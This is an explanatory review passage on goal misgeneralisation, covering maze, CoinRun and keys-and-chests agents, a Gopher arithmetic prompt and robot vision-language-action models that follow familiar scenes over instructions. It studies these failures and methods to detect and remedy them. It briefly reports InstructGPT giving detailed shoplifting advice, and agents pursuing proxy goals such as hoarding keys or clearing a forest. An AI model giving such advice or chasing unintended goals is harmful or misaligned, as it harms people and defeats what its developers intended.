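In the keys and chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

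Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for such failures. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, because otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions. Some other goal must also correlate with the reward during training and diverge from it later. Both conditions are common, so the outcome depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect the learned goal to depend on simpler features than the intended one, or to be achieved more often, as collecting keys is.

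### An agent or a device

Langosco and colleagues turned the difference between the two failures into a calculation. They take a path τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces, and compare two explanations of it. One is that it came from an agent with some goal *R*. The other is that it came from a device *d*, a fixed rule for acting that has no goal. Nobody knows in advance which goal or device to consider, so each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by their prior probability η:

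*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_*R* *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_*d* *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

A popular choice for *p*(τ | *R*) makes a path's probability grow exponentially with the reward it earns under *R*. On this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns low reward in the new environment and *p*_agent(τ) exceeds *p*_device(τ) on average. The probability that the agent is pursuing goal *R* is then proportional to *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*).

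They computed these quantities in a small grid where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. Lower numbers in the middle columns of the table mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour in the test | −log *p*_agent | −log *p*_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
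| Gets stuck when the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

For the policy that went to the old location, the difference of about 16 means that its path is millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and choosing a sensible range of candidate goals is also hard. For CoinRun, the maze and the keys, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a goal that fitted the behaviour they saw.

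The definition also does not require that the policy could have achieved the intended goal in the new environment. Shah and colleagues add this requirement. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or a few extra examples, would make it perform the task well. Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other task. This definition applies to any learning system, with or without rewards.

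Goals and capabilities are harder to separate in agents that plan by proposing targets and estimating whether they can reach them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that correcting false estimates reduces failures of both kinds, since the agent understands better what it can do and is less likely to choose a bad target.

### Shields, trees and needless questions

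An agent can create the unfamiliar situation itself. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid games, the agent earns a point for each apple, loses a point when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The reward was enough to tell the goals apart, since only apples earned points, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well over 25 steps. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

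Another agent learned to chop trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It began as a poor woodcutter, so for a long time every improvement in chopping brought more reward. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long period before learning to chop sparingly. This happened during training, without a separate test, because the agent's growing skill changed the environment it was learning from.

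Shah and colleagues' example with a language model used no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten sample dialogues about arithmetic. In each one, the expression had exactly two unknown letters, and the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. Gopher correctly asked for the missing values when a new expression had one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but all ten dialogues also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first". Gopher dates from 2021, so this is only weak evidence about current models.

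They are less sure about InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training contained few harmful requests, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as the intended rule did. However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. The model would behave the same way in either case, so only a record of the feedback could show which explanation is right.

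Shah and colleagues built many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The agent that followed a bad partner is better evidence than most, because its developers had not designed it to fail.

### Which goal carries over

Several goals can fit the same training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used an agent's training history to try to predict which one it would pursue. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some trained on one target and others on two in sequence. Another 190 agents trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

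Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Training had not determined what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects, yet the choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

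After training on a second target, the agents were still attracted to features of the first. Shapes generally influenced their choices more than colours did. Crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, by contrast, colour had more influence than shape. Both experiments used convolutional networks, so the type of network alone does not determine which feature has more influence.

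Brown and Young built a simple model of how these preferences form, in which an object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its features. The probability that an agent reaches a lone object before time runs out is e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*). Training on a target raises its value to a fixed level and divides the increase between colour and shape according to their salience, which the model estimates from the data.

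The estimated saliences are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. If all values start at zero and we ignore the model's smaller interactions between features, training on a red cross alone gives the cross shape 8.9 / (4.5 + 8.9), or 66%, of the required value. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red gets 4.5 / (4.5 + 3.5), or 56%, of the required value. When the target then changes to a red cross, red already supplies 56%, so only 44% is left to learn. The cross shape gets 66% of this remainder, or 29% of the total, and red ends up with 71%.

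The real agents showed the same pattern. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued the cross shape much less than one trained only on a red cross.

The table compares the model with simpler versions by the average divergence between predicted and actual choices, where zero is a perfect prediction. The first column of results is for agents whose training histories the researchers left out when fitting the model. For the second column, they fitted the model only to agents with one target and predicted the choices of agents with two.

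| Prediction based on | Held-out histories | Two targets, from one |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| All targets, ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Latest target only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The best predictor was therefore the full set of past targets, weighted by how salient their features were. The order of the targets mattered when two of them shared a feature, but it improved predictions little overall. On the data used to fit it, the full model correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs when the measure included reaching neither object, and in 79.0% when it compared only the two objects.

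This is good evidence that an unintended goal can be predictable, at least in a small world with a known list of features. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm throughout, and trained only one agent for each history. In a more realistic setting, someone would first have to identify the relevant features.

### Whether the policy really has a goal

A sceptic could object that talk of goals merely redescribes behaviour. On this view, saying that the mouse's goal is the corner adds nothing to the observation that it goes there. The definitions are open to this objection because Shah and colleagues explicitly do not require a system to represent its goal internally, and jbkjr and Langosco adopt the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

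Observers also face underdetermination, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. jbkjr and Langosco say the keys agent had learned to "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". A commenter suggested that its goal was instead to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". On that reading, the agent may still be pursuing the chests, but inefficiently, so it is unclear whether it has the wrong goal.

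The best reply is that a goal can predict an agent's behaviour in situations the observer did not use to choose that goal. Langosco and colleagues considered two possible goals for the CoinRun agent, moving right and reaching the end wall. To distinguish them, they built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which favours "move right".

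The same experiment shows why describing the agent as having a single goal may be too simple. The agent's network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. If the actor had chosen actions to maximize the critic's estimates, the agent would have stayed at the wall.

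Successful prediction of behavior is stronger evidence for some of these goals than for others. "Move right" might be little more than a habit of pressing one button and jumping over obstacles. Reaching the same corner takes a different route in each new maze, so that goal describes something a list of movements would miss. Neither case shows whether anything inside the network works as a goal.

A wrong goal would be easiest to detect in a system that stores its goal in readable form. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In both choices the assistant sees, she takes the only non-stop flight, which leaves at night and costs more than at least one alternative. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, but an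 assistant that uses them will seek out expensive night flights. Anyone who reads the weights can see the mistake before the assistant books anything.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests. The agent was trained to cross a grid where the target and the lava never moved. The tree solved that grid, but its rules showed that the agent had not learned the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the target.

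Deep networks are much harder to interpret. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes divided, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

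About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it had been in the same place. They could also often send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze by raising one of 32,768 activation values.

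This does more than redescribe the behavior, because the mouse's destination changed when the researchers changed something inside the network. It also suggests that "it learned the corner instead of the cheese" is too simple a diagnosis for this network. Although the mouse often ran past the cheese, it had an internal record of where the cheese was, and in some mazes it acted on that record. The researchers' control was only partial, though. Moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

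Evidence from inside a network can mislead if it comes only from familiar situations. jbkjr and Langosco recall an earlier analysis that appeared to show a CoinRun agent valuing the coin. When they used the same tools on levels with the coin moved, the agent generally no longer appeared to value it. Another commenter pointed out that the coin's position was not the only change, since the test levels also looked slightly different from the training levels. Internal evidence is most useful when it comes from situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

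### Remedies tried on these agents

Some tasks need more varied training than CoinRun, where moving the coin in just 2% of levels had a large effect. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built simplified versions of the maze and of keys and chests, and varied the share of training levels in which the intended and unintended goals required different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal in both games until such levels made up about 10% of the total. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the mouse could learn to seek the dish, 1% was enough.

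Rare levels have little effect because ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in one level in a thousand. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops within 0.001 of the best possible average reward, it may produce that agent.

Shah and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that trainers have to know what to vary. They imagine a scheduling assistant that was trained before the Covid-19 pandemic and learned to arrange meetings in restaurants for a user, Alice, because she had always met her friends there. Its trainers would not have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

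Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that looks for the important levels automatically. An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it gets. A second program, the adversary, picks levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse runs past cheese it could have reached, its regret is high, so the adversary supplies more levels of that kind.

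They prove that the ideal form of this method works. In their setting, the agent can see which level it is in, so a perfect policy would have no regret in any level. If training gets within ε of that ideal in the worst case, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels, however rare some were in training.

Real training only approximates this. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version, which could edit levels and knew the best achievable reward exactly, did well in all three games even when as few as one level in 100,000 did so. Usually the program has to estimate the best achievable reward from the best result so far. In keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high reward by chance in the levels that distinguished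 the goals, so the estimates were poor and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

The method also needs levels that separate the goals, or a way of creating them, and a correct reward on those levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that some levels may have regret that no policy can remove, for example because the agent can't see everything it needs. Once the agent's regret is no higher on any other level, the adversary keeps choosing those levels, and learning stagnates even though the agent could still improve on others. With their refined method, the agent continued to learn.

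A language model can supply information about the intended task that the training levels lack. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tests this on the maze. The researchers paused a mouse's training after two-thirds of the planned steps, described the task to GPT-4, and asked how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese was always in the same place. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places, and GPT-4 compared pairs of its paths. A network trained to predict GPT-4's preferences provided the reward for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes.

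The feedback improved on ordinary training for seven of the tested sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, and matched it for three. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A supervisor may therefore be useful for a task it can't perform. But the feedback did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place. The mouse went back to training in mazes where running to the corner was the same as running to the cheese, so even a better judge could not tell the two apart from its paths.

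## Whether robots follow the instruction or the familiar scene

Unlike the mouse in the maze, a robot that runs a vision-language-action model (VLA) receives an instruction for every task, which can resolve ambiguities in its demonstrations. For example, "pick up the red block" rules out "pick up whatever is on the left". But the instruction helps only if it affects the robot's movements. If each scene in the training data came with a single task, a policy could reproduce every demonstration by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction.

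### How a vision-language-action model works

Engineers build a VLA by adding a way of producing movements to a pretrained vision-language model and training the result on robot demonstrations. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, released in April 2026. Its vision-language part has about 4 billion parameters and takes in images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, takes the larger part's internal activity as input and outputs the next 50 movement commands together, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these commands before the model predicts a new set.

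The action expert produces movements by removing noise, a method called flow matching. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) describes the usual procedure. During training, a program mixes a demonstrated sequence of movements *a* with random noise ε to get (1 − *t*)*a* + *t*ε, where *t* lies between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict ε − *a*, the direction from the demonstration to the noise. When the robot acts, the program starts from pure noise and takes a few steps in the opposite direction (five in π0.7). Some other VLAs, such as OpenVLA, output movements as a string of symbols, much as a language model outputs words.

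Both kinds of VLA still learn by behaviour cloning, with the instruction ℓ as an extra input, so the policy's probability for a demonstrated movement *a* in situation *s* becomes π(*a* | *s*, ℓ). The training objective does not reward the policy for using ℓ when *s* alone is enough to predict *a*.

The action expert usually starts with random weights, which may make the problem worse. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that one demonstration contains many different images but only one instruction. They argue that a new action expert therefore learns to rely on the images, and that its training signal then damages the pretrained part's language abilities. π0.5 and π0.7 stop that signal from reaching the pretrained part.

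### Changing the scene, the words or the task

Much of the evidence that VLAs ignore instructions comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks. The instructions, objects and goals are identical, and the objects' starting positions differ only very slightly, so a policy can do very well by memorising one movement per task.

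When Zhou and colleagues made larger changes, models that had scored over 90% on the ordinary test fell to 0% in some conditions. Moving the objects and altering the task lowered scores the most. π0.5 did somewhat better than OpenVLA and π0, scoring 38% on one suite after the objects had moved.

Individual trials show how the policies failed. One instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still fetched the salad dressing. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

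*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and varied seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, image noise, the layout of the objects and the wording of the instruction. Success rates of around 95% fell below 30% in the worst cases. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different viewpoint and to 6.6% with a different starting pose. This fits the pen-holder experiment, in which π0 relied on the position of its own arm.

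Rewording the instruction did less damage than most of the other changes. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The policies understood the new wording.
2. They picked out a few keywords.
3. They hardly used the words.

The keyword explanation was unlikely, because some of the rewordings replaced the keywords and performance barely changed. To decide between the other two explanations, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction. It did about as well as before on the suite in which the tasks differ by object, and its performance dropped significantly only on the suite of long tasks. The researchers then named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

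Naming a different object makes this a crossed test, because the instruction points to one object and the familiar scene to another. A paraphrase cannot separate the two, because the correct movement stays the same and a policy that ignored every word would pass. Failing is also hard to interpret. π0 lost 33 percentage points when the wording changed, so the words did influence it, but it may have learned each sentence only as a label for one movement.

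Wu and colleagues ran several newer models on LIBERO-PRO. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

| What changes | Correct movement | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture or size of objects | nearly the same | 27.6 | 78.4 | 86.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | the same | 59.0 | 82.9 | 94.5 |
| Position of objects | different | 5.8 | 1.6 | 26.8 |
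| The task | different | 0.6 | 16.4 | 24.8 |

π0.5 looks almost perfect on paraphrases and poor on new tasks. As Wu and colleagues explain, a policy can cope with a new colour or a new wording by replaying nearly the same movements, but has to redirect them when an object moves or the goal changes. Their own method, which makes the model compute a short internal plan before it acts, raised the scores for moved objects and changed tasks to 39.3% and 37.1%.

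Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded on only about 1% of changed tasks, compared with 24.8% in the table, presumably because the two groups trained or tested it differently. Single figures from this benchmark therefore call for caution, but both groups found that π0.5 does far worse when the correct movement changes than on LIBERO's ordinary tasks.

### Training a robot without instructions

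A policy might ignore its instructions because it never needed them. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested this by training a VLA with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated tasks from the benchmark RoboCasa it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO:

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
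|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with one task. In the Goal suite, several tasks share a scene, so a policy can't tell from a picture of bowls, a stove and a drawer whether to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The suite has ten tasks, so a score of 9.8% is about what a policy would get by always doing the same one.

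Lian and colleagues explain the difference using entropy, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and ten have about 3.3. The information that the instruction ℓ and the action *a* share, beyond what the scene *s* already reveals, has an upper limit:

*I*(ℓ; *a* | *s*) = *H*(ℓ | *s*) − *H*(ℓ | *a*, *s*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *s*)

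If each scene appears with only one instruction, the conditional entropy *H*(ℓ | *s*) is zero, and the instruction adds no information to the scene. The instruction can add at most about 3.3 bits when ten equally common tasks share a scene.

This experiment shows that many benchmark tasks do not require instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The tests with blank and altered instructions are better evidence for that. The 97.4% on the Goal suite shows that a VLA can learn to use the words when the pictures are not enough. But choosing among ten familiar tasks is much easier than following a new instruction. On the same suite, π0.5 succeeded only 17% of the time when Wu and colleagues changed the tasks.

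The results on more varied data are less clear than Lian and colleagues suggest. They trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. They call the final training errors comparable, but the error was over 60% higher without instructions (0.13) than with them (0.08). In unfamiliar simulated scenes, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, whereas an ordinary version succeeded 55.2% of the time, so the instructions probably did matter there.

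The proposed remedy, LangForce, estimates two probabilities for an action, one from the images alone and one from the images and the instruction. Training rewards a high value of log [π(*a* | *s*, ℓ) / *p*(*a* | *s*)], which favours actions that the instruction makes more likely. This raised the success rate in the unfamiliar scenes from 55.2% to 66.5%.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-PRO, LangForce averaged 21% on changed tasks, against 1% for π0.5, but only 7% on moved objects, against 21% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce relied on language so much that it adapted poorly to the new layout. They instead trained the action expert on images and movements first and added the instructions afterwards, so that it had learned how to move before it was trained on the unbalanced data. The best version of their method scored about 27% on moved objects and 28% on changed tasks.

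### How datasets tie tasks to scenes

The scene can also reveal the task in datasets that aren't benchmarks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings made up of many smaller datasets that different groups collected separately. They found little variety within each dataset and little overlap between them, a pattern they call fragmentation. They then asked three policies trained on the collection to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three reached for a Coke can instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection.

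A simple model shows how fragmentation creates a surface cue. Suppose a collection consists of two equally large sub-datasets. Let *u* be something that matters to the task, such as which object to pick up, and *v* something that does not, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, *u* and *v* vary independently, but no object or viewpoint appears in both. Xing and colleagues measure the link between the two factors by their normalised mutual information:

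2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*))

This is 0 when the factors are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Its value follows in four steps:

1. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an example comes from. With two equally likely sub-datasets, that is 1 bit of information. Within a sub-dataset the viewpoint reveals nothing more about the object, so *I*(*u*, *v*) = 1.
2. The uncertainty about the object is 1 bit for the sub-dataset plus the average uncertainty within the two sub-datasets, so *H*(*u*) = 1 + (*H*(*u*₁) + *H*(*u*₂))/2. In the same way, *H*(*v*) = 1 + (*H*(*v*₁) + *H*(*v*₂))/2.
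3. Let *C* be the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. Then *H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*) = 2 + *C*/2.
4. The normalised mutual information is therefore 2 / (2 + *C*/2) = 4 / (*C* + 4).

If each sub-dataset has one object and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the object. If each has four equally likely objects and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8 and the result is 4/12, or 0.33.

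Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within sub-datasets weakens the misleading correlation. The formula supports this only in a relative sense. *I*(*u*, *v*) remains 1 bit however large *C* becomes, so the viewpoint always identifies the sub-dataset. Variety makes that bit a smaller share of what there is to learn, which may make a model less likely to use the shortcut, but removing the shortcut requires overlap between sub-datasets. For sub-datasets that overlap, they prove an upper limit of 1 − *C* / (*C* + 4 − *K*), where *K* measures how much the sub-datasets share, from 0 to 4. With *C* at 8, sharing half of everything (*K* = 2) lowers the limit from 0.33 to 0.2, and sharing everything lowers it to 0.

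Their experiments on LIBERO mostly agreed with the theory. Policies relied less on the viewpoint when each sub-dataset contained a wider range of viewpoints or when the two ranges were closer together. In one experiment, however, when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, success on crossed tests fell to zero because the added viewpoints served as more cues to the task.

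They also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with two cameras. One instruction always came with the first camera's view and another with the second's. When tests swapped these pairings, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time, and observers rated its reliance on the viewpoint at 0.6 out of 1. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the reliance score fell to 0.

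The new demonstrations probably worked because each viewpoint now came with two tasks, so the viewpoint alone no longer determined what to do. They did not supply the missing combinations, since they never showed either of the original objects from the other viewpoint. When collecting more data wasn't an option, generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint also helped, with 55% success and a reliance score of 0.15.

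### Different models trained on the same data

Whether a robot follows the instruction or the familiar scene depends on the model as well as the dataset. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, showing each task from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 and π0.5 took the shortcut in 99% and 100% of swapped trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

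SmolVLA completed only 10% of the crossed trials. But replacing its vision-language model with the previous version raised its shortcut rate to 45%, even though the demonstrations were identical. A variant with the vision-language model that scored best on general benchmarks also took the shortcut often. Neither size nor general ability predicted which models would follow the instruction.

To find out where the shortcut enters, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action-producing part of the network from reading one kind of input at a time, layer by layer. In early layers, the images pushed the planned action towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back towards the instructed task in later layers. In the models prone to shortcuts, the instruction's correction was weak or pushed the action further from the instructed task.

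Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the images a less reliable guide to the task. During training, a small extra network tries to identify the task from the image features. Training uses this network's errors to improve it, but reverses the error signal before passing it to the image-processing part, which therefore learns to make the task harder to identify. Because the features that reveal the task keep changing, the policy does better to rely on the instruction, which stays the same. The table gives averages over three training runs.

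| Model | Shortcuts before | Success before | Shortcuts after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language part | 45% | 4% | 0% | 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so scrubbing had changed which input the policy relied on without removing the task information from them. A more direct method, which penalised the policy for attending to the images, left π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

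Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot. In the demonstrations, a purple cup with a blue towel in the background always went to the left, and a green cup without the towel always went to the right. In trials where the instruction conflicted with this pattern, the SmolVLA variant with the older vision-language part always followed the cup and towel before scrubbing and always followed the instruction afterward.

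The method is less reliable for π0.5. In one of its three training runs the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%, and average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues tested only pairs of tasks, and they chose the strength of the scrubbing by checking performance on crossed trials, which requires knowing the misleading cue in advance. Nobody yet has a dependable way to choose that strength from ordinary test results.

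### Higher scores on the newer tests

Some scores had improved a great deal by late 2026. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the VLA ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus without further training. It succeeded in 80.03% of them, compared with 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO. It scored 65.67% with changed viewpoints, where π0 had scored 15.8%, and 60.77% with changed starting poses, where π0 had scored 6.6%.

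This is progress in coping with unfamiliar conditions, but it is weak evidence that the model follows instructions. The model scored 83.86% with reworded instructions, but a policy that ignored the words could do the same, because none of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus alters which task is correct. Fei and colleagues' test with a different target object is a separate experiment and does not count towards the overall score.

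In *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether policies could recombine what they had learned. They made one change at a time to familiar LIBERO tasks: a different destination, target object or scene, or an object the policy had never seen. Five leading models, including π0.5, X-VLA and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, succeeded on 86% to 98% of the original tasks. Their average success rates on the altered tasks ranged from 8.5% to 39%, with π0.5 the highest. X-VLA and GR00T N1.7 never succeeded when the task moved to a different scene.

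Like the agent that ran skilfully past the coin, the robots had often kept the skill they needed but were heading for the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues split success into the probability of approaching the correct object or destination and the probability of finishing the job from there. They found that the policies tended to fail at visual grounding, which means finding the object named in the instruction in the current image. Once a separate program had guided the gripper to a familiar position near the correct object, the unchanged policy could often complete the movement. This guidance raised success on altered tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot.

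### Instructions that reverse the data

The strongest evidence that a robot can follow an instruction that conflicts with its training data comes from π0.7. Ai and colleagues looked for tasks that their training data always showed done one way, then asked for the reverse. In the data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In "Reverse Bussing", the robot was told to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. In "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the company had only collected demonstrations of moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

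Both are crossed tests on real robots, in which the instruction conflicts with a strong habit. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and the intermediate model π0.6, which struggled with both tasks.

Part of the success came from subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. A second model, an image generator with 14 billion parameters, can produce them from the current camera views and the next step of the instruction. π0.7 receives these images along with the text, and the generator replaces them when the step changes or four seconds have passed. This simplifies the policy's problem to finding the movements that lead from the current view to the pictured one.

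Subgoal images were critical for success on the reversed fridge task. The image generator had learned from a huge variety of web images, in which food goes into fridges as well as out of them, so it did not share the robot data's bias. The generator, which is separate from the policy, therefore did much of the work of turning the unusual instruction into a goal. This makes no practical difference to the user, but it makes the success weaker evidence that robot training itself taught the policy to follow language.

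π0.7 and its predecessors all did well with ordinary requests, such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 was clearly better with unusual ones, such as a request for the object a person would use to eat soup, and subgoal images again improved its performance. It also followed sequences of three to six instructions more successfully than the earlier models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training. People could also talk it through a long task for which the company had collected no robot demonstrations, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, by giving it one step at a time.

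π0.7 differs from the LIBERO policies in its data as well as its design. Its training covered many tasks, homes and kinds of robot, and included failed attempts and videos of people. Each robot recording could carry notes on its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so the model could learn from a clumsy attempt without taking clumsiness to be the aim. In a test on folding laundry, adding lower-quality recordings improved a model trained with these notes but could make a model without them worse.

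To check whether task variety mattered, Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of their data that covered the most diverse tasks and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

The failures on LIBERO and the success of π0.7 are compatible. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 also had large and varied pretraining, but the versions that failed were then trained on a small set of simulated tasks in which the scene often indicated what to do. Those tests show how a narrow final stage of training can leave a capable model following the scene. π0.7 attempted its reversed tasks without any such stage. The amount of training data alone doesn't explain the difference, since policies trained on the million recordings of Open X-Embodiment still reached for the Coke can. The important factor seems to be whether the data contain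 many tasks that could happen in the same place, so that the instruction helps distinguish them.

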